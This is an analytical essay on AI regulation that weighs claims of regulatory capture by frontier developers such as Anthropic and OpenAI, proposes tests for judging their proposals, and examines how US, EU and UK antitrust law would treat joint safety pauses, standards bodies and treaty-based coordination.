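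Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, also accused the leading companies of wanting "cartel-like policy". He predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would protect themselves by telling people that open-source models were bad (Information Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said the companies wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). He was giving a personal opinion, prompted partly by the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. The administration has also called that request "moat-digging", according to Law360.

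Critics who want regulation have raised similar concerns. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) argues that Trump is foolish to reject regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argues that Anthropic can't afford to lose the industry's effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing extremely fast. Anthropic filed draft paperwork for a stock-market listing in early June, shortly before Amodei published his essay on binding regulation.

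The concern about regulatory capture is serious. The leading developers have the best information about the risks, would probably fund the standards body and could pay the evaluators. Some of them also want restrictions on chips and copying that would hurt cheaper Chinese competitors. Each proposal has a plausible safety reason, but together they could give a few companies considerable control over who competes with them.

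Gomez also has a commercial interest. His company, Cohere, sells AI to banks, telecommunications companies and defense ministries, and would gain if they became wary of depending on American developers. In April it agreed to acquire Germany's Aleph Alpha, in a deal that would value the combined company at around $20 billion (Fortune, 2026). This interest doesn't refute his argument, but it is a reason to check it as carefully as Amodei's.

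### The companies' reply

The best argument against the charge of regulatory capture is that the strictest proposals would bind the companies that made them. Under the rules Amodei proposed in June, Anthropic's own models would be among the first that officials could block. A company that only wanted to burden small rivals could have asked for cheap paperwork requirements with no exemption for small developers, without giving officials power over its main product.

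Warnings about the danger also come from people outside the companies, including some of their critics. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Yoshua Bengio has warned about loss of control for years, and Transformer, an AI news site, headlined an October 2026 interview with his advice that people who prioritize safety should leave frontier AI companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed cap would stop the leading companies from training new frontier models.

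People who leave well-paid jobs to warn about AI have a weaker commercial motive than their former employers. Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote in September that AI could "kill us all", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed such predictions as unscientific. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, so commercial interest can also lead someone to play down the danger.

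Much of the industry's political money has gone toward fighting regulation, which is hard to explain if incumbents generally expect to gain from it. Andreessen, who warned about "bootleggers" who would profit from AI regulation, later became a major donor to the super PAC Leading the Future. But companies' interests differ, and one company could still want a rule that the others oppose.

Amodei gave his account of this history in a post in early December, which appeared in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He said he had read public choice theory, the economic study of self-interest in government, while working on California's SB 1047. He concluded that capture was real in some industries but that critics' application of it to AI regulation made almost no sense. That goes too far, because AI companies can gain from high fixed costs or control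 over approvals just as airlines and carmakers could. His experience with SB 1047 is stronger evidence. He says that when Anthropic gave the bill cautious support, the other large companies hated it and an investor made extreme threats to get Anthropic to oppose it outright.

### What researchers have found

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early study of capture in AI policy by Kevin Wei and colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about what they had seen or feared. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues governments consider, thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine the management of information. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals to the detriment of others. The interviews identify possible channels of influence but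 don't measure how often companies succeeded, and they predate the companies' 2026 proposals.

An agreement at the White House on September 29, 2026 fits the experts' concern about weak regulation. Executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment that leaves audits to their own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties, according to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026). Trump also signed it. Former FTC chair Lina Khan called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). By endorsing self-regulation, the government may have benefited the companies more than a favorable licensing system would.

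The most detailed recent study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), found little support for one version of the information theory, in which businesses overwhelm officials with technical literature. It examined 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information related to AI, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. A small cluster of organizations made more than half of all self-citations.

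This is useful evidence about citations but weaker evidence about dependence on the industry. Suppose a developer tells an agency, without citing a source, that a logging rule would slow training by 5%. The study's method would count no source, yet the agency might have no other figure to use. Private meetings also leave no public comment to count, so Tran and colleagues limit their conclusion to public comments.

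Influence on the final rule is harder to measure. Tran and colleagues cite research on American rulemaking in general that found well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence. But they cite another study, of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. A reference to a company's comment in an agency's explanation of a rule is therefore not enough to prove influence or capture.

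Companies can also influence the research that officials read. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent call for "evidence-based" AI policy had industry affiliations that the article didn't disclose. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of several AI companies. Demanding better evidence before regulating is often sensible, but it also delays regulation, so readers needed to know who would benefit. Yew and Judge (2025), cited by Tran and colleagues, make a related argument that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that suit the companies.

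None of these studies traces a clause from a company's draft into law and compares the result with what officials would otherwise have written. That comparison would come much closer to Carpenter's standard.

### Four tests for a proposal

Until someone does that work, a drafter can test each proposal separately, because a company may ask for one rule that serves the public and another that mostly serves the company's own interests.

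*Would the rule cost its advocate money?* Anthropic's June framework could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a month if it blocked a release, based on the earlier figures. But a company can accept a large cost if its rivals' costs are larger, so the drafter should estimate both. The September commitment costs its signatories very little, so their agreement to it is uninformative.

One test for regulatory capture is whether people with no stake in the company support the actual text of its proposal. Agreement that AI is dangerous isn't enough. Many people who share Anthropic's fears rejected its draft federal bill, which Politico published in October. They objected that it was too weak, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Gomez worries that the leading companies will write rules that restrict everyone else. These complaints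 could both be right if a law were hard for newcomers to satisfy but easy for incumbents.

The leaked draft is the best test so far of whether companies still support regulation when a bill becomes binding, because Amodei says the draft was an attempt to turn the June framework into legislative language. The table compares the draft with the framework.

| Question | June framework | Leaked draft |
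|---|---|---|
| Who can be an evaluator? | Independent evaluators under a rating and assignment system | Evaluators can certify themselves, with no licensing requirement |
| Who can block a model? | A government agency | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| What happens to state laws? | Congress overrides them only if federal rules are at least as strict | It overrides state frontier AI laws and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

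The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to later set standards for evaluators or safe models. It improved on the FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan House bill, in some areas, including company security and the risks of automated AI research. But on each question in the table, the change favored developers.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted in law, partly because the company's ideas about pacing were so new. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a draft needn't contain everything its sponsor wants, but still found this one unacceptable as a starting point. In December, Amodei conceded that the draft would have overridden too much state law and should not have looked like a complete bill. He now says federal rules should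 mainly set a minimum that states can exceed.

Other evidence is more favorable to Anthropic. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. Amodei lists Massachusetts among the states where Anthropic has helped advance bills stronger than California's SB 53. Supporting a bill that other large developers oppose is more convincing than publishing an essay, and supporting the final text would be more convincing still.

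The hardest test is whether a neutral drafter would choose the same text, but it can separate a good idea from a version of it that suits the companies. A neutral drafter might well require independent evaluation, but probably would not let evaluators certify themselves, because developers could then hire the least demanding one.

The court requirement is less clear-cut. Amodei argues that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become careless, while one that has to justify its decisions in court may be more rigorous. This is plausible, although he offers no figures. But the draft told the court to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, and not, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out, the harm from leaving the model in use. A neutral drafter who accepted Amodei's reason for involving a court would surely include both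 kinds of harm.

Before it reads a company's draft clause, a government could give two small teams the same technical facts and ask each to write its own version without seeing the company's. If both teams chose a threshold and review process similar to the company's, the company's draft would look more reasonable. If both left out an exemption that the company had included, the company should have to explain why it is necessary. The technical facts would need to come from sources independent of the company, or the teams could repeat its errors.

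By these tests, the June framework looks mostly like a sincere attempt at regulation, though the way developers would hire evaluators is a weak point. The leaked draft fails on self-certification and on how far it would limit state action. Congress hasn't enacted it, so it is an example of self-interested drafting rather than successful capture.

### Sincere warnings and self-serving rules

In Bruce Yandle's example, Baptists sincerely supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, and the bans still helped bootleggers. For the same reason, an AI executive's sincerity doesn't show that a proposed rule is fair. Suppose an executive believes that powerful open-weight models will help criminals attack hospitals, and proposes a ban on releasing the weights of any large model. The ban would also remove the company's cheapest competitors. A narrower ban, covering only models that test above a set level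 of hacking ability, might prevent nearly as many attacks while leaving most of those competitors in business. The executive could sincerely prefer the broader ban without noticing how much commercial interest had influenced the choice.

People can write such a rule without being cynical. Amodei says he never read the leaked draft because it wasn't part of a full-scale effort to pass a bill. In a large company, one person can write the warning while lawyers and policy staff, whose job is partly to protect the company, write the clauses. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar point about regulation in general: companies often shape rules in subtle ways that reflect their business interests, without corruption.

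Drafters can therefore take a company's warning seriously while rejecting the rule it proposes. They should also consider Amodei's claim that training and releasing models teaches a company how a rule will work in practice. For example, an engineer may know that a test that looks strict is easy to pass. The company can tell the drafters this without writing the replacement test.

### What changes in a treaty

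An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. This process leaves a public record, which let Tran and colleagues study thousands of comments, including some that agencies hadn't posted and that they got through a freedom-of-information request. Treaty negotiators often work in private and have no general duty to answer outsiders. Open-weight developers, consumer groups and university researchers might therefore have no chance to challenge what a company tells a delegation it advises.

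Mistakes in a treaty would also last longer than mistakes in domestic law. New York amended its RAISE Act about three months after the governor first signed it. Changing a treaty takes the consent of other governments, and any government whose companies benefit from a mistake has a reason to refuse. Technical annexes are easier to amend, but a company favored by the original version would still have a head start.

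Governments may also favor their companies deliberately. Canada and Germany formed an AI alliance two months before Cohere's deal with Aleph Alpha, and Cohere presented the deal as the commercial side of that commitment. Fortune's article on Cohere quotes an argument for this kind of policy: "We have to back champions and not spread our bets." A Canadian delegate who protected Cohere in a treaty might be following government policy. Capture theory explains this poorly because it assumes officials should keep their distance from the companies they regulate.

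Rivalry between governments partly limits regulatory capture. Chinese negotiators would look hard for clauses that favored American companies, and American negotiators would look for clauses that favored Chinese ones. But neither side has much reason to object to a clause that protects the leading companies in both countries. For example, they might agree to require a license to release a model, which OpenAI and Alibaba could easily obtain but a newcomer in Brazil or India could not. Görgen already describes governments in the Global South as watching American decisions about AI from the sidelines.

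Countries without a frontier developer should help write the clauses on thresholds, licenses and exemptions, because their own interests, especially in cheap access to models, differ from the incumbents'. The negotiators could also publish the draft annexes for comment. Exemptions that expire every year would help too, because a company would have to persuade governments to renew its exemption, rather than its competitors having to persuade them to remove it.

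## Antitrust limits on developers acting together

Frontier developers that advise negotiators will often want to talk to one another first. They might look for a common definition of training compute, or discuss how a slowdown could work before any government requires one. But antitrust law restricts what they may agree on, because they are direct competitors. American law matters most, because most of the leading developers are American and both the government and their customers can sue them.

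### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so developers that each decide independently to delay a model don't violate it, even if they do so in the same week. But courts can infer an unwritten agreement from what companies say and do.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then argue that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that something less restrictive would have worked just as well.

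Courts skip this inquiry for a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or limit output. Under this "per se" rule, the agreement is illegal whatever the companies' reasons for it. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, with up to ten years in prison for individuals, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might apply the per se rule to a joint pause, because in form it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output outright. The Court made an exception and used the rule of reason because college teams can't run a league without agreeing on some rules, though the NCAA still lost. AI developers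 would have a hard time using that exception, since each can sell a model without the others' help.

### Why safety may fail as a defense

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule that stopped its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978 as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court did not need to decide whether low bids made buildings less safe, because Congress had already chosen competition. Anyone who thought competition was too dangerous in a particular industry had to persuade Congress to make an exception.

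A developer might defend a pause by arguing that competition between AI companies could cause a catastrophe. That is much the same argument, and the developer might lose the case even if it were right about the danger.

Companies can still raise safety by arguing that an agreement makes a market work better, for example because a common test lets hospitals compare models they couldn't evaluate themselves. This argument suits an agreement on testing much better than one on slowing down. It also leaves out most of what worries people about advanced AI, since most victims of a catastrophe wouldn't be the companies' customers. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for that reason, but a company's lawyers couldn't count on it.

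### Joint work, from low risk to high

The table gives a rough judgment of how American courts would treat five kinds of cooperation. The details of an arrangement could easily change how a court would treat it.

| Joint conduct | Antitrust risk | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Low | Publish the results, or offer them to every developer on the same terms |
| Advising governments together on treaty text | Low if the companies only advise | Make no promises to one another about their own conduct |
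| Setting technical standards | Moderate | Open membership, balanced voting and a right of appeal |
| Exchanging compute figures or release plans | High, especially for future plans | Send the information separately to a government or independent body |
| Agreeing to slow down | Highest, possibly illegal per se | Wait for a legal requirement or a legal exemption |

Sharing safety research rarely restricts anyone. If Anthropic tells Google how to detect a model that is deceiving its users, both companies can still release whatever they like. The antitrust risk rises if they also agree that neither will use a better method until the other has it.

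Standards are riskier because they can exclude a competitor. In the 1970s, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers had a highly influential safety code for boilers. An executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device helped write a question to the society about a new rival's design. He was also vice chair of the committee that handled such questions, and its reply allowed his company's sales staff to tell customers that the rival's product was unsafe. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable. An AI standards body would run the same risk if engineers from OpenAI or Google helped decide whether a newcomer's model had passed.

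Exchanging information can be illegal even if nobody agrees to act on it, because a company that knows its rivals' plans has less reason to compete. A developer that learned that its two closest rivals would release nothing before June could delay its own model without losing ground to them. In April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quoted Omeed Assefi, then the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, saying he wanted to make sure that AI companies "aren't running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration".

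Combining companies' figures is a common remedy, but it works badly in an industry with so few leading companies. If two developers published a joint total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, each could subtract its own compute to find the other's. American guidance for hospitals, which the agencies withdrew in 2023, treated surveys of prices and wages as safe if at least five providers contributed, none accounted for more than a quarter of any figure, and the data were at least three months old. Frontier developers would struggle to meet the one-quarter limit. A treaty panel that needs compute records should therefore collect them from each company separately and not share them with the others.

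### Asking governments for rules together

Competitors have much more freedom when they jointly ask a government for something. In the 1950s, railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The truckers sued, but in *Noerr* (1961) the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't cover genuine attempts to influence legislation, even if the aim is to ruin a competitor. The Court confirmed in *Pennington* (1965) that the same protection applies to attempts to influence executive officials.

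Under this "Noerr-Pennington" doctrine, five developers could probably give the US delegation a joint draft of a treaty annex, even a self-serving one that excluded synthetic data from the compute count. The delegation could reject it. Politicians have to guard against regulatory capture themselves, because antitrust law doesn't address it.

The doctrine doesn't protect a sham, such as a series of baseless objections that a company files only to delay a rival's license. It also protects false statements less in court-like proceedings than in ordinary lobbying. This could matter if a treaty body held formal hearings on exemptions.

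The antitrust protection for joint lobbying doesn't cover a boycott meant to pressure a government. In 1983 a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., agreed to take no new court-appointed clients until the city raised their fees. The city gave in. The Supreme Court later held that the boycott was illegal per se, although the lawyers had wanted legislation and their old fees were low. Developers could jointly ask Congress to ratify a treaty, but if they agreed to stop training until it did, they might be in the same position as the lawyers.

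Developers can also face antitrust liability for how they act in private standards bodies. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. Many states and cities routinely made the code into law, so the steel makers argued that they had been petitioning governments. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Allied Tube* (1988) because the association was a private body whose members had economic interests in the result. A jury had awarded a plastic conduit maker $3.8 million in damages, before the tripling that antitrust law requires.

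Under this case, developers that advise a panel of government delegates drafting a technical annex would have a good claim to protection. They might have a much weaker claim if they wrote the annex inside an industry-run body and governments copied it.

*Foreign governments and international bodies.* The Supreme Court hasn't settled whether the doctrine covers petitions to other countries. In 1971 a federal court in California refused to apply it to an oil company's dealings with a ruler in the Persian Gulf, because it thought those dealings had little in common with American politics. A federal appeals court took the opposite view in 1983. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in their 1995 guidelines that they would treat petitions to foreign and American governments alike, but that policy doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

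The law on international bodies is even less certain. A treaty council of governments looks more like a legislature than like the fire association, so joint advice to it should have a fair chance of protection. American developers could reduce the risk by submitting joint papers through the US delegation, because they would then be making their request to an American official, who could decide whether to pass it on.

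### A pause that starts with a failed test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed the most detailed scheme for a joint pause. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to control it.
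5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step makes the scheme useful but also creates the main antitrust problem. If only the company whose model failed the test stopped, a rival could train a similar model a month later. But when the rival stops too, it is reducing its output because of another company's test result.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead sees little risk if each developer decides for itself under public pressure, since there is no agreement. A contract among the developers carries much more risk, because they would be promising to limit supply. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and tells the developers when to pause. This is easier to defend, but the separate promises still act as a joint restriction.

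An old Supreme Court case suggests that signing separate contracts might not do much to protect developers from antitrust liability. In 1934 a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight recipients and demanded restrictions on how cheaper cinemas could show their films. The Court inferred an agreement among the distributors, without evidence that they had spoken to one another, because each knew the plan depended on the rest. Developers that signed identical contracts with one auditor would also know that their plan depended on the other developers.

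Felstead explains that the features that make a pause work also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. In an ordinary cartel case, a plaintiff may spend years looking for evidence of what the companies promised and how they detected cheating. A well-designed pause would put most of that evidence in writing: the commitment, the duty to notify the others, the verification and the penalty for leaving. A vague understanding would be harder to prove, but it would do almost nothing for safety.

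The Anthropic Institute's June offer has the same problem. A company that says it would pause if its rivals verifiably did so is inviting them to agree to a joint pause. It would be safer to make the offer to governments, by promising to support and obey a binding rule that applied to every developer.

### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei wrote in his September 12 essay that it would help if governments mediated, and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

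FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson criticized the request on the day Lehane spoke. He said that when companies seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off." Godoy called his remarks the first public indication of the Trump administration's view, although Ferguson said that the president would set the policy.

On September 18, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They say the slowdown would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable, and that the coordination mostly took place on the day of Amodei's essay, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury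 trial.

The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. In their account, the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer. Stan reports that they also cite the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without a waiver as evidence of intent.

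The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or any agency to regulate AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This is sensible, because the Noerr-Pennington doctrine would probably protect such requests. But the essay may still be used in court, since a judge can sometimes admit a protected petition as evidence of why a company did something else.

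The case appears to be at an early stage, since the coverage dates from September and mentions no ruling. The companies will probably ask the judge to dismiss it. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, the plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behavior by competitors alone isn't enough.

Public statements can sometimes meet that standard. In 2015, passengers sued the four largest American airlines, partly because their executives had publicly praised "capacity discipline", or restraint in adding seats. A judge let the case go ahead, and American and Southwest later settled for a combined $60 million without admitting wrongdoing. But the passengers could also cite the airlines' actual decisions about how many seats to offer.

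The AI plaintiffs have a harder task because praising an essay isn't the same as promising to follow it. Musk's "Dario is right" is particularly weak evidence of a promise. OpenAI had delayed its Astra model before Amodei published, which suggests it made that decision on its own. Lehane's statement weakens this defense, though, because the companies had apparently been talking by then. Much depends on what they discussed, since talks about a standards body would be far easier to defend than talks about release dates.

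Proving damages would also be difficult, because nobody knows how good the models would otherwise have been. Suppose 10 million subscribers paid $20 a month, and a slowdown made a year's subscription worth 5% less. Their loss would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling. Companies worth close to $1 trillion could pay that, but an injunction that stopped them from discussing pace at all would hinder a future agreement more than the damages would.

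The administration's position hardened in October, when it called the companies' request "moat-digging". Law360 reported that the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which goes considerably further than Amodei's narrow waiver for safety conversations. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also rejected the request as "a ruse", but accepted that safety talks should take place under suitable rules.

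Antitrust specialists seem more divided about the means than the aim. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 17, 2026) collects expert views on whether cooperation on slowing AI needs special protection. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought even guidance should avoid weighing safety against lost competition, since *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it and the agencies aren't qualified to do it. A third preferred direct regulation of AI, because the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to make it safe.

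The U.S. Chamber of Commerce chose the panel itself, so the answers don't measure opinion across the profession. They are still useful because the experts gave reasons, and because one might have expected a business lobby to find more support for an exemption.

### Legal routes to cooperation

Developers may not need a new antitrust exemption for much of their safety work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes allow more coordination than the debate over a waiver suggests, though they offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The table compares the main options.

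| Route | What the companies get | Main weakness | Enough for a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | The agency's view of one proposed plan | Customers and states can still sue | Probably not |
| General agency guidance | A public account of what the agencies consider safe | Courts needn't follow it, and a new administration can withdraw it | Probably not |
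| Standards-body law | Rule-of-reason treatment and no triple damages | Protects the body, not the companies taking part | No |
| Government-sponsored voluntary agreement | A defense in federal and state antitrust cases | Needs the president and attorney general to approve it | Possibly |
| Statute | An exemption, or a legal duty that replaces the agreement | Congress has to pass it | Yes, if the text covers it |

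A business review letter works best for a specific and limited plan. For example, several developers might describe how they intend to share reports of dangerous model behavior and ask whether the Justice Department would object. A favorable letter would only state the department's current intentions, but it would make a case against the developers harder to win and reassure cautious lawyers. One expert on the Chamber's panel suggested that the agencies reply promptly. Speed matters because a model can become outdated while its developer waits for an answer.

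General guidance would help more companies at once. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing information about cyberattacks in a properly designed way, and they could say something similar about AI safety tests. They withdrew their broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry on the subject, and Felstead reports that several respondents asked them to protect safety work by AI developers. Felstead wants new guidelines to explain when the rule of reason would apply to a pause. But Ferguson would have to help issue them, and he is deeply suspicious of the companies' motives.

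The law on standards bodies offers limited help. Courts judge a body with open and balanced procedures under the rule of reason, and if it notifies the antitrust agencies, it is liable only for actual rather than triple damages. Congress deliberately left the participating companies out of this protection. A related law protects joint research ventures, but it generally excludes agreements that restrict what members may research elsewhere, as a pause would.

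*Government-sponsored agreements.* The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies to help provide for national defense. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Officials chair the meetings that develop the agreement, and a full transcript is required. The Trump administration used this law in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. The law might work for AI, but past agreements mostly aimed to secure supplies, so an opponent would probably challenge one meant to slow AI development.

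The oil industry offers a closer precedent for a treaty. After the 1973 oil crisis, the United States and other countries agreed to share oil in an emergency through the International Energy Agency. The agency needed the oil companies' data and help, so in 1975 Congress gave American companies an antitrust defense for approved work under the program, with officials monitoring their meetings. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement for developers that advise its technical body, protecting named tasks done under supervision. Antitrust law would still apply to the companies' other dealings.

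Congress has also considered narrower protection. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a limited antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a proposed bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Protection for security work is easier to justify than protection for a slowdown, because sharing a warning about a hacking technique doesn't reduce what anyone can buy.

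A law requiring developers to pause would be better than an antitrust exemption allowing them to agree on a pause. Under an exemption, the companies would choose the trigger and length of the pause, and they might choose the terms that hurt their rivals most. A statute requiring every developer to stop at a stated threshold would leave them much less to agree on.

### When a treaty becomes law

Writing a treaty into binding domestic law would largely remove the antitrust problem for the conduct the treaty required. Felstead argues that a company doing what a statute requires isn't conspiring with its competitors. If American law capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic could both stop there without agreeing with each other to do so.

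The president's signature on an agreement would not be enough to protect developers from antitrust claims. Many treaties have no direct effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them, and an informal deal with China would have even less legal force. The implementing law should list the required conduct, including any data that companies must exchange, and expressly override both federal and state antitrust law.

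Encouragement from officials doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law. In the 1930s, oil companies organized a program to buy surplus gasoline and keep prices from falling. They argued that federal officials had known about the program and gone along with it. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1940 because Congress had specified how to get immunity and the companies hadn't followed the procedure. Trump also signed the "morally binding" commitment that AI executives signed in September, but his signature is unlikely to protect any private agreement the companies make to carry it out.

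The law would also protect companies from antitrust suits only for conduct it required. Suppose that, under the 10^26 cap, the companies privately agreed to stop at half that level, or to take turns releasing new models, each in its own quarter of the year. Customers could sue over either agreement because neither would be necessary to obey the cap. A treaty that set a total for the whole industry and left the companies to divide it would create the same problem, so governments should set each company's share themselves.

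Bargaining between developers before the treaty takes effect is the hardest part to protect from antitrust liability. If developers jointly recommend a training compute cap of 10^26 operations to negotiators and also agree to observe it until ratification, the recommendation is probably lawful, but the agreement to observe the cap may not be. A government that wants early restraint could ask each company for a separate written commitment and keep each company's answer from its rivals. If the commitments have to depend on one another, the government could use one of the approved procedures.

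Chinese companies could face American antitrust claims too, if a joint slowdown affected American customers. In 2005, American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices. The makers argued that Chinese law had required it, but a jury found against them, leading to a judgment of about $147 million. In 2021, after a long dispute over what Chinese law meant, an appeals court threw the case out, out of respect for China's legal system. An AI treaty could avoid a similar dispute by having each government publish an official list of what it requires its developers to do.

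### Europe and Britain

EU law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including agreements to limit output or technical development. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Companies can defend an agreement if it brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. This test is more flexible than the American per se rule, but a pause would still be difficult to defend because the companies would have to prove all four conditions.

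Legitimate technical cooperation can turn into a cartel, as it did among German carmakers. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss equipment for cleaning diesel exhaust. Much of this was legitimate, but they also agreed on tank sizes for the cleaning fluid and told one another that they wouldn't clean exhaust much beyond what the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler wasn't fined because it had reported the cartel. Developers who agreed to a pause would say they were preventing harm, whereas the carmakers had agreed to withhold a public benefit. But AI engineers who meet to discuss safety tests could drift into an agreement like the carmakers' by settling on the least demanding test.

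British law has much the same prohibition as EU law. In 2023 Britain's competition authority published guidance for agreements that fight climate change. Under it, companies can count benefits to all British consumers, including people who don't buy the product, and can ask the authority for informal advice in advance. Similar guidance for AI could count benefits to people who don't buy AI products but would suffer in a catastrophe.

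British ministers can also exclude an agreement from the prohibition to avoid a conflict with the UK's international obligations. For example, a treaty that clearly required developers to share test results would give ministers a basis for protecting the meetings where developers shared them.
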